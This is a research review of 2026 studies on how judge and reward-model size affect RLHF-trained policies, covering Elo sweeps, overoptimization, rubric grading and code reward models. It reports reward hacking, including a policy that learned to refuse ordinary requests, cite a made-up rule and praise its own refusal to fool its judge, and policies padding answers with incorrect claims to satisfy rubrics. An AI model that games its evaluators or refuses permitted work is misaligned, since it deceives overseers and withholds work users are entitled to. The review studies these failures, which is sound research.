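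The policies learned through online DPO. A policy wrote two stories for each prompt, and the judge compared them twice, with the order swapped. If the two verdicts contradicted each other, the team dropped the pair. Most runs lasted about 460 steps, and every 10 steps the team collected new stories for the gold judge to compare. They converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess:

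chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A rating lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 means winning 91%. Only rating differences within one set of comparisons are meaningful. Unless otherwise noted, the ratings below are averages over a run's five best checkpoints.

The grid shows which pairings the team ran. Each filled cell gives the judge's size divided by the policy's.

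| | 0.6B judge | 1.7B judge | 4B judge | 8B judge | 14B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B policy | – | – | 6.7 | – | – |
| 1.7B policy | – | – | 2.4 | – | – |
| 4B policy | 0.15 | 0.43 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 8B policy | – | – | 0.5 | – | – |

Each of the eight pairings has one run with an Answer-Only judge and one with a Thinking judge, which makes 16 runs.

### Judges larger than the policy

For the 4B policy, these are the ratings with judges at least as large as the policy:

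| Judge size | Answer-Only | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 1,467 | 1,326 |
| 8B | 1,513 | 1,488 |
| 14B | 1,630 | 1,437 |

With Answer-Only judges, the gains continue up to the largest judge. As scored by the gold judge, the policy trained with the 14B judge would beat the one trained with the 4B judge about 72% of the time. Matching the judge to the policy's size wasn't enough to get the best result in this sweep. *LM as RM* similarly names a reward model larger than the policy as one of two critical ingredients of its method.

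The 8B Thinking judge slightly beat the 14B one, and its policy also had the higher peak (1,507 against 1,451). A lead of about 50 points corresponds to winning 57% of the time, and since each rating comes from a single run, that lead could easily be chance. Both judges beat the 4B Thinking judge by more than 100 points, so the benefit of using a judge larger than the policy looks better supported than the order of the top two.

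A larger Thinking judge also seems to delay the peak. The 4B policy peaked around step 320 with the 4B judge, step 460 with the 8B judge and step 440 with the 14B judge. With Answer-Only judges, all three runs peaked between steps 420 and 460, so close to the end of training that their ratings might have kept rising in a longer run.

A study with longer runs suggests they would eventually have fallen. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies of 4B to 8B for up to 1,200 steps, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. The smaller judges were again Qwen3 models, from 1.7B to 14B, and gave a score without written reasoning. Larger judges generally raised the peak gold score and delayed its decline. But by the end of training every policy had overoptimized severely, including a 4B policy trained with the 14B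 judge. A KL penalty didn't prevent this.

A larger judge therefore probably allows more useful training, but it only postpones overoptimization. The step counts in the two studies aren't comparable, because Liu and colleagues used GRPO with numerical scores.

### Larger policies with the same judge

Under the 4B Answer-Only judge, larger policies ended with higher ratings. The 8B policy reached 1,645, the highest rating of all 16 runs, with a judge half its size. It didn't necessarily gain the most from training, because larger policies also write better before training, but the smaller judge was clearly still useful.

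With the 4B Thinking judge, by contrast, the two largest policies peaked early, the 4B policy near step 320 and the 8B policy near step 130. The 8B policy still had the highest peak of the four, so a developer who stopped each run at its peak would have preferred it.

In a separate set of comparisons, the gold rating of the 4B policy trained with the 4B Thinking judge fell by about 300 points between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from that judge rose by about 160. This is typical overoptimization. The 8B policy may have peaked earlier because it began exploiting the judge's weaknesses sooner, which would fit NVIDIA's experience with its largest policy.

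KL measurements could show whether the early peak conflicts with OpenAI's finding that policies of two sizes peaked at almost the same KL distance. Raychev and colleagues have KL values for these runs but don't treat them as reliable, because earlier processing smoothed some of them and the details of that processing are partly lost.

Relative size can't be the only cause of the early peaks. The 8B policy with the 4B Answer-Only judge had the same size ratio and peaked at step 450.

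Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested relative size more directly by using GRPO to train 0.5B and 1.5B policies on grade-school math problems. Off-the-shelf judges read each solution without seeing the correct answer, and the policies were rewarded for convincing them. Wang tracked the wrong answers that a judge would have rejected at the start of training and counted how many it later accepted.

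The key comparison is between two pairings:

- a 0.5B policy with a 3B judge, which is about six times its size
- a 1.5B policy with a 7B judge, which is about five times its size

The 3B judge was accepting half of those wrong answers after about 26 steps, while the 7B judge took about 90 steps to reach that point. If relative size determined how long this takes, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long as the 7B judge. A second comparison of this kind showed the same pattern. The judge's ability seems to have mattered more than its advantage over the policy, although Wang cautions that 12 pairings are too few to separate the two statistically.

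Policy size had mixed effects. With the 3B judge, the larger policy took slightly longer to get 30% of those wrong answers accepted. With the 7B judge, the two policies took about as long to reach 30%, but the larger one reached 50% in about half the steps. The policies were very small, and only one judge was smaller than its policy, so these results provide little evidence about a strong policy facing a much weaker judge.

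Wang's results also support using larger judges, within limits. For the 0.5B policy, the share of those wrong answers that the judge came to accept fell with judge size in each of three model families:

| Family | Smaller judge | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 82% (3B) | 37% (7B) |
| Llama 3 | 83% (3B) | 67% (8B) |
| OLMo 2 | 99% (1B) | 85% (7B) |

The larger judges are all about the same size, but the share ranges from 37% to 85% among them. Model family mattered at least as much as model size.

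### A formula for both sizes

Raychev and colleagues summarized their 16 runs with a simple formula:

rating = constant + a · log₂(policy size) + b · log₂(judge size)

Here a is the number of Elo points gained from doubling the policy's size, and b is the number gained from doubling the judge's size. For Answer-Only judges, a is 176 and b is 136. For Thinking judges, a is 119 and b is 116. The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in ratings across the runs.

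We can check the Answer-Only figures by starting from the run with a 4B policy and a 4B judge, which was rated 1,467. Moving to a 14B judge is log₂(14/4) = 1.81 doublings, so at 136 points per doubling, the formula predicts a gain of 246 points.

| Change | Predicted rating | Observed rating |
|---|---|---|
| Policy from 4B to 8B | 1,643 | 1,645 |
| Judge from 4B to 8B | 1,603 | 1,513 |
| Judge from 4B to 14B | 1,713 | 1,630 |

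The prediction for the larger policy is almost exact, but the result with the 14B judge is 83 points below the prediction. This suggests that returns diminish once the judge is larger than the policy. As the judge grew from 4B to 14B, the policy gained about 90 points per doubling of judge size, compared with the 136 that the formula gives for the whole range.

The 8B judge makes this reading less convincing. It already falls 90 points short of its prediction, but going from 8B to 14B then added 117 points, slightly more than the 110 predicted. If returns were fading steadily, that last step should have fallen furthest short. The 4B run used as the starting point may instead have come out unusually well. In that case, every prediction based on it would be too high, and the close match for the larger policy would be partly luck.

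A miss of 83 points isn't remarkable, because the formula is typically off by about 51 points for a single run and could easily be off by about 70 for the difference between two runs. The near-perfect prediction for the 8B policy is a weak test of the formula, because that run helped determine the value of 176. The team also had to estimate three numbers for each judge type from only eight runs.

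There is a more basic problem for anyone who wants to know whether relative size matters. The formula assumes that doubling the judge is worth the same number of points for every policy. If a large policy needs a large judge, doubling the judge should be worth more when the policy is large. Testing this would require adding a term such as:

c · log₂(policy size / 4B) · log₂(judge size / 4B)

In every run, either the policy or the judge has 4B parameters, so one of the two logarithms is zero and the term vanishes. The formula would therefore fit equally well with any value of c. More seeds for the same pairings wouldn't help, but even one new pairing would be more informative, such as an 8B policy with an 8B judge, for which the formula predicts 1,645 + 136 = 1,781.

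When 12B parameters were divided between the two models, Answer-Only judging did better with an 8B policy and a 4B judge (1,645) than with a 4B policy and an 8B judge (1,513). With Thinking judges, the 4B policy and 8B judge did better (1,488 against 1,402). So even in this one setting, neither model was consistently the better one to enlarge. Equal parameter totals also don't mean equal compute, because a Thinking judge has to generate its reasoning for every comparison.

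Other training choices could matter more than either size. The coefficient β in online DPO controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to its reference model. In separate runs with an Answer-Only judge, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak rating from under 400 to over 1,100. The size sweep used a β of 0.02 throughout, and a larger judge might help more or less at another value.

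### More accurate judges, worse policies

The Thinking judges were more accurate than the Answer-Only judges at every size, measured by agreement with the gold labels on human stories. Yet policies trained with the Answer-Only judges peaked higher in seven of the eight pairings, and by an average of 126 points across all eight. The exception was the 0.6B policy, which peaked at 1,048 with the Thinking judge and 1,013 with the Answer-Only judge. The Answer-Only judge's advantage was largest for the 8B policy, at about 300 points.

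Among Thinking judges, too, higher accuracy did not always produce a better policy. The team saved a 4B judge at several points during its training, as its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%, and trained a policy with each version. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the one with 82.3%. Format can't explain this difference, since both versions reason before answering, but this comparison also rests on single runs.

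Razin and colleagues' work on reward variance doesn't readily explain the results. Online DPO uses only the judge's choice between two stories, not scores whose gaps could be too small.

DPO does make some mistakes more costly than others, though. Let Δ be how much more training has raised the log-probability of the better story than that of the worse one. The loss is −log σ(βΔ) if the judge picks the better story and −log σ(−βΔ) if it picks the worse one. Subtracting the gradients of these two losses gives:

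effect of a wrong verdict on the gradient = β · (gradient of Δ)

A wrong verdict hardly matters when the two stories are almost identical, because the gradient of Δ is tiny, but it can push the policy a long way in the wrong direction when they are very different. Two equally accurate judges can therefore do different amounts of harm. Accuracy on human stories also doesn't show how a judge handles the policy's stories, or which pairs the team will drop because the judge contradicts itself. Raychev and colleagues didn't measure these effects, so this remains a possible explanation.

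In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch on medical and scientific questions. Asking gpt-oss-20b for ratings from 0 to 10 instead of true-or-false verdicts made its judgments less accurate in all four settings. But the policies trained on the ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons, probably because ratings produce fewer ties and GRPO learns less when responses tie.

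The sweep also varied when the judge wrote its critique. Putting the verdict before the critique gave the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons. When a weak judge writes the critique first, a bad critique may lead to a bad verdict. This can't explain why verdict-first judging also tended to beat judging without a critique, since a later critique can't change an earlier verdict. The wording of the prompt may explain that result, and many of the differences were small.

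### Why another team found the opposite

Earlier research gave some reason to expect that reasoning would help the judges. *Generative Reward Models* (2024), which shares two authors with the sweep, reported that judges trained on their own reasoning matched Bradley-Terry reward models on familiar tasks and did much better on unfamiliar ones. A policy's output becomes less familiar to the judge as training proceeds, so judges trained this way should have had an advantage.

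In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the type of judge mattered more than its size. Policies trained with 4B and 8B reasoning judges kept improving according to the gold judge's scores, while policies trained with non-reasoning judges, even the 14B one, collapsed.

Much of the disagreement may come from how the two studies trained their reasoning judges. Liu and colleagues first trained theirs to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then used GRPO. When they skipped the imitation step, the policies overoptimized much as they did with non-reasoning judges, although the 4B judge's agreement with the gold judge fell by less than one point. Raychev and colleagues trained their Thinking judges with GRPO alone, because their gold judge doesn't write any reasoning to imitate.

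However, imitating a model's reasoning doesn't always produce a good judge. Fein and colleagues trained story judges on explanations written by GPT-4.1, and accuracy dropped from 78% without reasoning to 72% with it. In the 2026 sweep, a 4B judge that imitated the reasoning of an off-the-shelf 32B model was only 64.7% accurate, compared with 83.2% for GRPO. Imitation may work best when the reasoning comes from the judge that supplies the gold labels.

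The policies' success in Liu and colleagues' experiments was also largely fake. An 8B Llama policy learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite a made-up rule against them, and then praise its own refusal. The gold judge rated these responses highly, and rewriting its instructions to warn against the trick didn't stop it. On a public creative writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's responses over Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

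So the gold reward can rise because the policy has learned to deceive the gold judge too. A reasoning judge that closely imitates the gold judge may make this easier, because outputs that deceive one are more likely to deceive the other.

### How far to trust the gold ratings

The same concern applies to the sweep. Raychev and colleagues found no invented rules in their policies' stories, but their gold judge is an Answer-Only Qwen3 model, which might favor policies trained by judges of its own type. It might also favor policies trained by larger judges, since a 14B Qwen3 judge probably resembles a 32B one more closely than a 0.6B judge does, and some of that resemblance may come from shared quirks. Part of the gain from larger judges could then come from policies matching the gold judge's quirks rather than writing better stories.

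The team checked the comparison between judge types with another model, the 235B version of Qwen3. It compared stories from the best Answer-Only and Thinking checkpoints of the 4B policy:

| Judge size in training | Answer-Only wins | Wins implied by the gold ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 17 of 40 | about 27 of 40 |
| 14B | 25 of 40 | about 33 of 40 |
| Total | 42 of 80 | about 60 of 80 |

The team calls the total of 42 wins inconclusive because it is so close to half. It is also far below the 60 or so expected from the Elo gaps, so the advantage of Answer-Only judges probably depends a good deal on the evaluator. The 235B model is another Qwen3 model that answers without reasoning, and it used different criteria. It didn't compare policies trained with judges of different sizes, so the evidence for larger judges still comes entirely from the 32B gold judge.

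The stories also lost variety despite their high ratings. With the 4B policy and the 4B Answer-Only judge, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. Anyone who read more than a few stories would detect this, but a judge that is shown only two at a time can't, and a larger judge working in the same way wouldn't fix the problem.

Each rating in the sweep comes from a single training run. The team's error estimates cover uncertainty about the comparisons between stories, but not how much results vary when the same policy is trained again. Wang's repeated runs suggest that this variation could be large. With a 1.5B policy and a 7B judge, one run took 51 steps to get half of the initially rejected wrong answers accepted, two took about 90, and a fourth still hadn't reached half after 150. The difference between peaks at steps 130 and 320 is large enough to be interesting, but one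 run of each isn't enough to establish it.

Raychev and colleagues also tried one task other than stories, using OpenOrca, a dataset of general instructions. They trained a 1.7B policy with off-the-shelf judges of several sizes and evaluated the results with a 32B model that reasons before answering. The off-the-shelf judges had not been trained on preference data, so the experiment can't show whether the gains from larger trained judges extend beyond fiction. Training the judge made a big difference in the story experiments, where the 4B policy peaked at 961 with a trained 4B Answer-Only judge and at only 476 with an untrained one.

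## Weak and strong judges in medicine, tool use, search and code

Other experiments from 2026 tested stronger judges on tasks with more definite standards than fiction. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI used judges that check answers to medical and science questions against a rubric, a written list of criteria. They trained the same 7B policy with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o-mini's size, so this compares judge quality more than judge size.

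### Grading against a rubric

Each prompt has its own rubric. A question about treating a disease might come with one criterion for naming at least three symptoms and another for advising the reader to see a doctor. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

reward = (weight of the criteria met) / (weight of all criteria)

If the weights add up to 10 and the answer meets criteria with weights of 5 and 2, the reward is 0.7. The team then trained the policy on these rewards with GRPO.

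Three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as a reference panel. They graded the same answers with the same rubrics as the judge, but their grades did not affect training. Any gap between the judge's reward and the panel's therefore comes from how they apply the rubrics.

### The exploitation rate

To find out how much of the policy's progress was real, Mahmoud and colleagues compared its answers every 25 training steps. They looked at the criteria that the training judge credited now but hadn't credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel members reject:

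exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

If the policy gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion counts as exploited only if every panel member rejects it, which keeps the estimate low.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
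| Medicine | rises from 39% to 65% | 15–21% throughout |
| Science | rises from 63% to 75% | 19–28% throughout |

The rate can rise because the policy collects more undeserved credit or because it runs out of real improvements. The second may have happened under the weak judge, since the panel's scores leveled off partway through training. Either way, by the end most of the new credit from the weak judge was undeserved.

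The team also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria from physicians. These are the scores in percent:

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

Under the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 with a gain of 7.8 points, then lost about a fifth of that gain. (The loss is a quarter according to the paper's text, but 19% when calculated from its scores.) Under the strong judge, the score rose until about step 350 and then held steady, with a best gain of 10.5 points. Both runs used the same policy and optimizer, so limited room for improvement and poor optimization can't fully explain why the weak judge's run stopped improving.

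Each of these curves comes from a single training run, but the two judges differ in the same direction in both fields and on HealthBench.

A developer who only has the weak judge can still avoid the decline by stopping at the right time. The judge's own reward is no help with this, because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric:

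gap = average of [ log p(answer given the prompt) − log p(answer given the prompt and the rubric) ]

The average is per token. The gap is normally negative and moves toward zero as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being prompted. In all four runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. Even with perfect timing, the developer would get only three quarters of the strong judge's gain on HealthBench.

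### Larger policies under the weak judge

NVIDIA reported that larger policies exploit a reward model's weaknesses more. If so, the exploitation rate should climb faster for larger policies. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical runs under the weak judge with 14B and 32B policies. At both sizes, as at the original size, the rate began near 39% and climbed by about 25 percentage points.

The larger policies also earned higher scores from the panel. When trained against an equally weak judge, the 7B policy's panel score peaked at step 250 and the 14B policy's at step 200, while the 32B policy's was highest at step 400, its last checkpoint. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' early finding that a larger policy doesn't overoptimize sooner, and extends it to a 32B policy with a judge that applies a rubric.

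The result may not hold for policies as large as NVIDIA's. The team also didn't train the 14B and 32B policies with the strong judge, so we don't know whether larger policies gain more from a better judge.

### A larger judge can be a worse one

Before choosing the two judges, the team compared several candidates with the panel's majority vote on answers from the 7B policy. The last two columns give each judge's errors as a share of all the medical criteria.

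| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 1.0% |

Qwen3-30B-A3B has about one and a half times as many parameters as GPT-OSS-20B, but it disagreed with the panel on medical criteria four times as often. Within the GPT-OSS family, a model six times as large agreed with the panel only 1.7 points more often. Parameter count is a poor guide to which model will grade well.

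Almost all of Qwen3-30B-A3B's errors gave undeserved credit. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, finds that rubric judges in general fail mostly by accepting too much. Wrongly accepting bad answers is probably more harmful in training than wrongly rejecting good ones, because it rewards the policy for producing bad answers, whereas wrong rejections slow its learning.

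The policy may not find the judge's error. The review describes an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit six of them and never exploited the other two.

*QUBRIC* (2026) varied the size of the judge used in training and kept everything else fixed, including the rubrics. Training with a 32B judge produced policies about as good as training with a 235B judge or a proprietary frontier model. The paper attributes this to the judge needing to apply a given rubric reliably, which takes less general ability than deciding what a good answer looks like. That seems partly right, but Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is about the same size as the 32B judge, applied medical rubrics badly.

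### What the strong judge did not fix

The strong judge gave about a seventh as much undeserved credit as the weak one, but it made the same kinds of mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 cases of undeserved credit from all four runs. In 36%, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it inferred a point the answer never made. In most of the rest, it accepted something related in place of the exact point.

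Some of the exploitation that remained under the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, may be the panel's error. The team compared the models' grades with those of medical experts using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, the unanimous panel 80.5 and GPT-4o-mini 76.3, so the strong judge matched the experts about as closely as the panel did.

The rubrics caused a more serious problem. The team asked the panel's three models to compare answers from the policy before and after it was trained with the strong medical judge. The models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers scored about a point higher for completeness, but almost a point lower for factual correctness, nearly three points lower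 for conciseness and about a point lower for overall quality.

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewards answers for containing something, and less than 9% rewards them for avoiding errors or unwanted material. The policy learned to write longer answers, which grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and the number of incorrect claims rose with the length. A larger judge can't prevent this, because even a judge that applies the rubrics perfectly would reward these longer answers.

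The comparison without rubrics may exaggerate the damage. The models were instructed to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one, which put the trained policy at a disadvantage. On HealthBench prompts, they preferred the untrained policy by a much smaller margin, choosing it in 57% of the comparisons with a clear winner. Still, the trained policy's HealthBench score had risen by about ten points over the same training, so part of that rise probably reflects longer answers rather than better ones.

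The strong judge did help here too. Under the weak medical judge, overall quality fell by more than two points.

### Three sweeps of judge size

Three other teams varied judge size directly while keeping the policy fixed.

In *Are Tools Always Beneficial?*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained AutoTool, a 7B model that answers questions about images and can zoom in when it needs to. The judges were Qwen2.5-Instruct models from 7B to 72B. The judge's job is unusually easy because it is given the correct answer. A program first checks whether AutoTool's answer matches the correct one exactly. If not, the judge decides whether the two mean the same thing, as "tan" and "The countertop is tan" do.

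*CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models with 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters to score programs without running them. Each reward model outputs a numerical score and was trained with the usual pairwise loss. The policy was an 8B model.

*RANGER* (Mikhaylov, Konoplev and colleagues, 2026) uses a lightweight network trained from scratch as the policy, instead of a language model. The network moves through a knowledge graph (a web of linked facts, such as "Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris") and collects facts that bear on a question. A judge with 8B, 24B or 128B parameters decides whether the collected facts support a target statement and gives a reward of 0, 0.5 or 1.

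*LongR* (2026) pairs verifiers of 1.7B, 4B and 32B with policies of both 4B and 8B for reasoning over long texts. The verifier is a frozen model that estimates information gain, which is a narrower task than judging a whole answer.

The table shows how much each doubling of judge size added. It leaves out the knowledge graph experiment because the paper's text gives an exact score for it only with the 24B judge. Scores from different tasks aren't comparable.

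| Task and policy | Judge size | Judge size ÷ policy size | Score | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image questions, 7B policy | 7B | 1 | 80.1 | – |
| | 14B | 2 | 85.9 | 5.8 |
| | 32B | 4.6 | 88.0 | 1.8 |
| | 72B | 10 | 90.1 | 1.8 |
| Code, 8B policy | 1.7B | 0.2 | 35.4 | – |
| | 4B | 0.5 | 37.2 | 1.5 |
| | 8B | 1 | 38.6 | 1.4 |
| Long texts, 8B policy | 1.7B | 0.2 | 34.6 | – |
| | 4B | 0.5 | 36.2 | 1.3 |
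| | 32B | 4 | 36.8 | 0.2 |
| Long texts, 4B policy | 1.7B | 0.4 | 35.1 | – |
| | 4B | 1 | 35.4 | 0.3 |
| | 32B | 8 | 36.1 | 0.2 |

From 14B to 32B, for example, is 1.19 doublings, so a gain of 2.1 points is 1.8 per doubling.

### Where the returns flatten

For AutoTool, the gains from a larger judge flatten after 14B. The table shows scores on V\*, a test of small details in large images. The untrained policy scored 69.1. Training with a judge of the policy's size added 11 points, and training with the 72B judge added 21. On two other image benchmarks, the gain was also large up to 14B and smaller after it. The later gains are less certain because V\* has only 191 questions, and each of the last two increases in judge size added four correct answers.

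It's odd that judge size mattered so much, since the judge is given the correct answer. Ma and colleagues blame noisier rewards from the smaller judges, but they didn't measure how often each judge was wrong. Their reward may also make errors more harmful. The policy gets a bonus for using the zoom tool and answering correctly, and a penalty for using it and answering incorrectly, so a wrong verdict also gives the policy a misleading signal about when to zoom. Training without the tool, presumably with the standard 72B judge, still reached 85.3 on V\*, which is higher than the complete method scored with a 7B judge.

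The code experiment shows no clear flattening, but its largest reward model is only as large as the policy, so it can't show whether a larger one would have helped.

On long texts, the 8B policy's returns from a larger verifier flatten at 4B, half the policy's own size. As a rough test, the grid also shows no sign that a verifier has to match its policy's size. Increasing the verifier from 4B to 32B improved the 8B policy by 0.60 points and the 4B policy by 0.64. If matching mattered, the 8B policy should have gained more, because only it started with a verifier smaller than itself.

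The step from a 1.7B to a 4B verifier suggests that relative size matters. It added 1.6 points for the 8B policy but only 0.4 for the 4B policy. With the smallest verifier, the 8B policy finished half a point behind the 4B one. Perhaps a very poor verifier hurts a larger policy more, but the verifier doesn't have to be as large as the policy. Chance could also reasonably explain differences this small.

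In the knowledge graph experiment, increasing the judge's size beyond 24B brought little improvement. Mikhaylov and colleagues had another model answer 150 questions from the facts that the policy collected. With the 24B judge, the answers scored 0.697 out of 1, against 0.673 for a conventional search method that involves no training. With the 8B judge, the score was substantially lower and fell below that of the conventional method. The 128B judge is more than five times as large as the 24B one but raised the score only marginally. The 24B judge's lead over conventional search amounts to fewer than four questions, so the drop with the 8B judge is the more convincing result.

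That drop is also evidence against relative size as the main factor. The paper doesn't report the policy's size, but an 8B judge is almost certainly many times larger than such a lightweight network, and it still wasn't good enough. It was also the most generous of the three judges during training, while the 128B judge was the strictest. A small judge here seems to fail like a weak rubric judge, by accepting too much.

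There doesn't seem to be a single judge size, or ratio of judge size to policy size, at which a larger judge stops helping. The easiest judging tasks also aren't the first to stop benefiting from larger judges. AutoTool's judge only had to compare two short answers, yet it still improved noticeably up to 14B, much like the judges in the creative-writing sweep.

### A reward model smaller than its policy

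Zhu and colleagues also used their 8B reward model to train a 14B policy, and compared the results with those from training on unit tests, which run each program and check its output. If the 8B model were too small for the larger policy, the reward model's advantage over unit tests should shrink. The table shows this advantage for three sets of training problems, in points averaged over four code benchmarks.

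| Training problems | 8B policy | 14B policy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| KodCode | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| rStarCoder | 0.6 | 2.2 |

The advantage was at least as large for the 14B policy on every set. This is good evidence that a reward model can be smaller than its policy and still be useful. It's less clear that the reward model worked better for the 14B policy in absolute terms, because unit tests can miss errors too, and a stronger policy may exploit those gaps more. KodCode and rStarCoder both use automatically generated tests. One rStarCoder problem allows inputs up to 30, but its tests only go up to 9, so a program that is far too slow for the larger inputs still passes.

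When the team extended the 8B policy's training with the 8B reward model from 250 steps to 650, both the reward and the share of correct programs kept rising. So a reward model the same size as the policy doesn't always lead to overoptimization, at least in a run of this length. The run used a KL penalty, which the team found helpful for stability.

Differences in quality between reward models of similar size were larger than the effect of size. The 1.7B model scored 35.4, higher than two existing reward models, AceCodeRM-7B (33.2) and the 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 (29.3). Part of its lead came from two safeguards the team added to training, which checked that the code was syntactically valid and gave a reward of zero if it wasn't. With the same safeguards, the Skywork model reached about 32.0, still well below the 1.7B model.

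The Skywork model averaged 41.2 when it selected the best of eight programs, while the 1.7B model averaged 38.2. But the policy trained with the Skywork model was about six points worse, so a developer who relied on best-of-8 sampling would have chosen the wrong reward model.

The 8B CodeScaler model is the Skywork model trained further on about 52,600 pairs of correct and incorrect programs, plus some programs written for the wrong problem. With the safeguards in place for both reward models, that training raised the policy's score by 6.6 points, twice the gain from moving from a 1.7B to an 8B reward model. The pairs came from an earlier run of the same 8B base model on the same DeepCoder problems, so the reward model had already been trained on programs much like the ones it would score.

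## Preference data and ensembles as substitutes for a larger reward model

If better training pairs usually help more than a larger reward model, as they did in the CodeScaler experiments, a developer could keep a small reward model and spend the money on preference data instead. How well this works depends on how quickly extra data stops helping and whether a small model can learn the preferences in the data.

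### A limit set by the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the value of extra comparisons in 2022. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a deliberately simplified model of RLHF. It has a large pool of possible responses, and the true quality of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The developer has labels for M pairs, chosen without knowledge of their quality, and can move the policy at most K nats from its starting point. The starting policy knows nothing about quality, so its responses average μ. Training can raise that average by at most:

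gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, and each has a short proof.

The K term comes from a standard inequality in information theory. For any quantity f, the average of f under the trained policy is at most the KL distance plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the starting policy. Let f be t · (quality − μ), where t is any positive number. Under the starting policy, quality is normally distributed, so that logarithm is t²σ²/2. This gives:

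t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and choosing the t that makes the right side smallest, √(2K)/σ, leaves gain ≤ σ · √(2K).

The M term comes from counting. M pairs contain at most 2M different responses, and the labels carry no information about any others, whose expected quality stays at μ. So the policy can gain only by picking labeled responses that are relevant to the prompt, and on average there are at most 2pM of those. Even a perfect choice gains no more than the lead of the best one over μ. Call that lead Z, or zero if none of them beats μ. Then e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t · (quality − μ)) over the relevant labeled responses, so its average is at most (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms gives:

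t · gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM) + t²σ²/2

This is the previous inequality with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the same choice of t completes the proof.

The limit doesn't depend on how the developer learns from the labels, so within the theoretical model no reward model can beat it, however large. A poor reward model can still fall well short of it. The team also proves that an ideal learner with well-chosen comparisons gets within a factor of about √2 of the limit once K and the dataset are large, even if the labels contain random errors. A larger reward model could therefore still help by getting closer to the limit.

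The formula implies that extra data soon adds very little. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 10.3 to 12.6, which increases its square root by only about 11%. The full limit grows a little faster if few responses are relevant. With p at 1%, it rises from 3.58σ to 4.17σ, or 17%. With the smaller dataset, an ideal optimizer would gain nothing from moving the policy more than about 6.4 nats.

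### How the formula did in a test

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70B gold model and Qwen3 reward models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B. A 4B policy wrote responses to 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labeled 300 pairs for each prompt. The team trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons, then recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N sampling reached on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192.

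A curve of the form a + b · √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation for the 0.6B reward model, 98.9% for the 1.7B one and 97.2% for the 4B one. Curves that grow in proportion to M or √M fit much worse. A curve using log M without the square root fit almost as well for the 0.6B model (99.0%), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. So the evidence for rapidly diminishing returns is much stronger than the evidence for the square root of log M. Because the fitted curve includes the constant a, the measured gain needn't grow by the 11% in the example.

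These fits describe the shape of each curve, not its height. Two reward models could both fit the formula perfectly even if one produced twice the gain of the other, so a good fit at every size isn't evidence for or against a larger reward model. The team also enlarged its datasets by adding prompts, and the smallest covers only two. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from the variety of prompts, which Hou and colleagues had found more valuable than extra solutions to the same prompts.

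The team selected or reweighted responses from the same 4B model that had generated the training pairs, instead of training a policy. The reward models therefore never scored the kind of responses a policy produces after reinforcement learning changes it.

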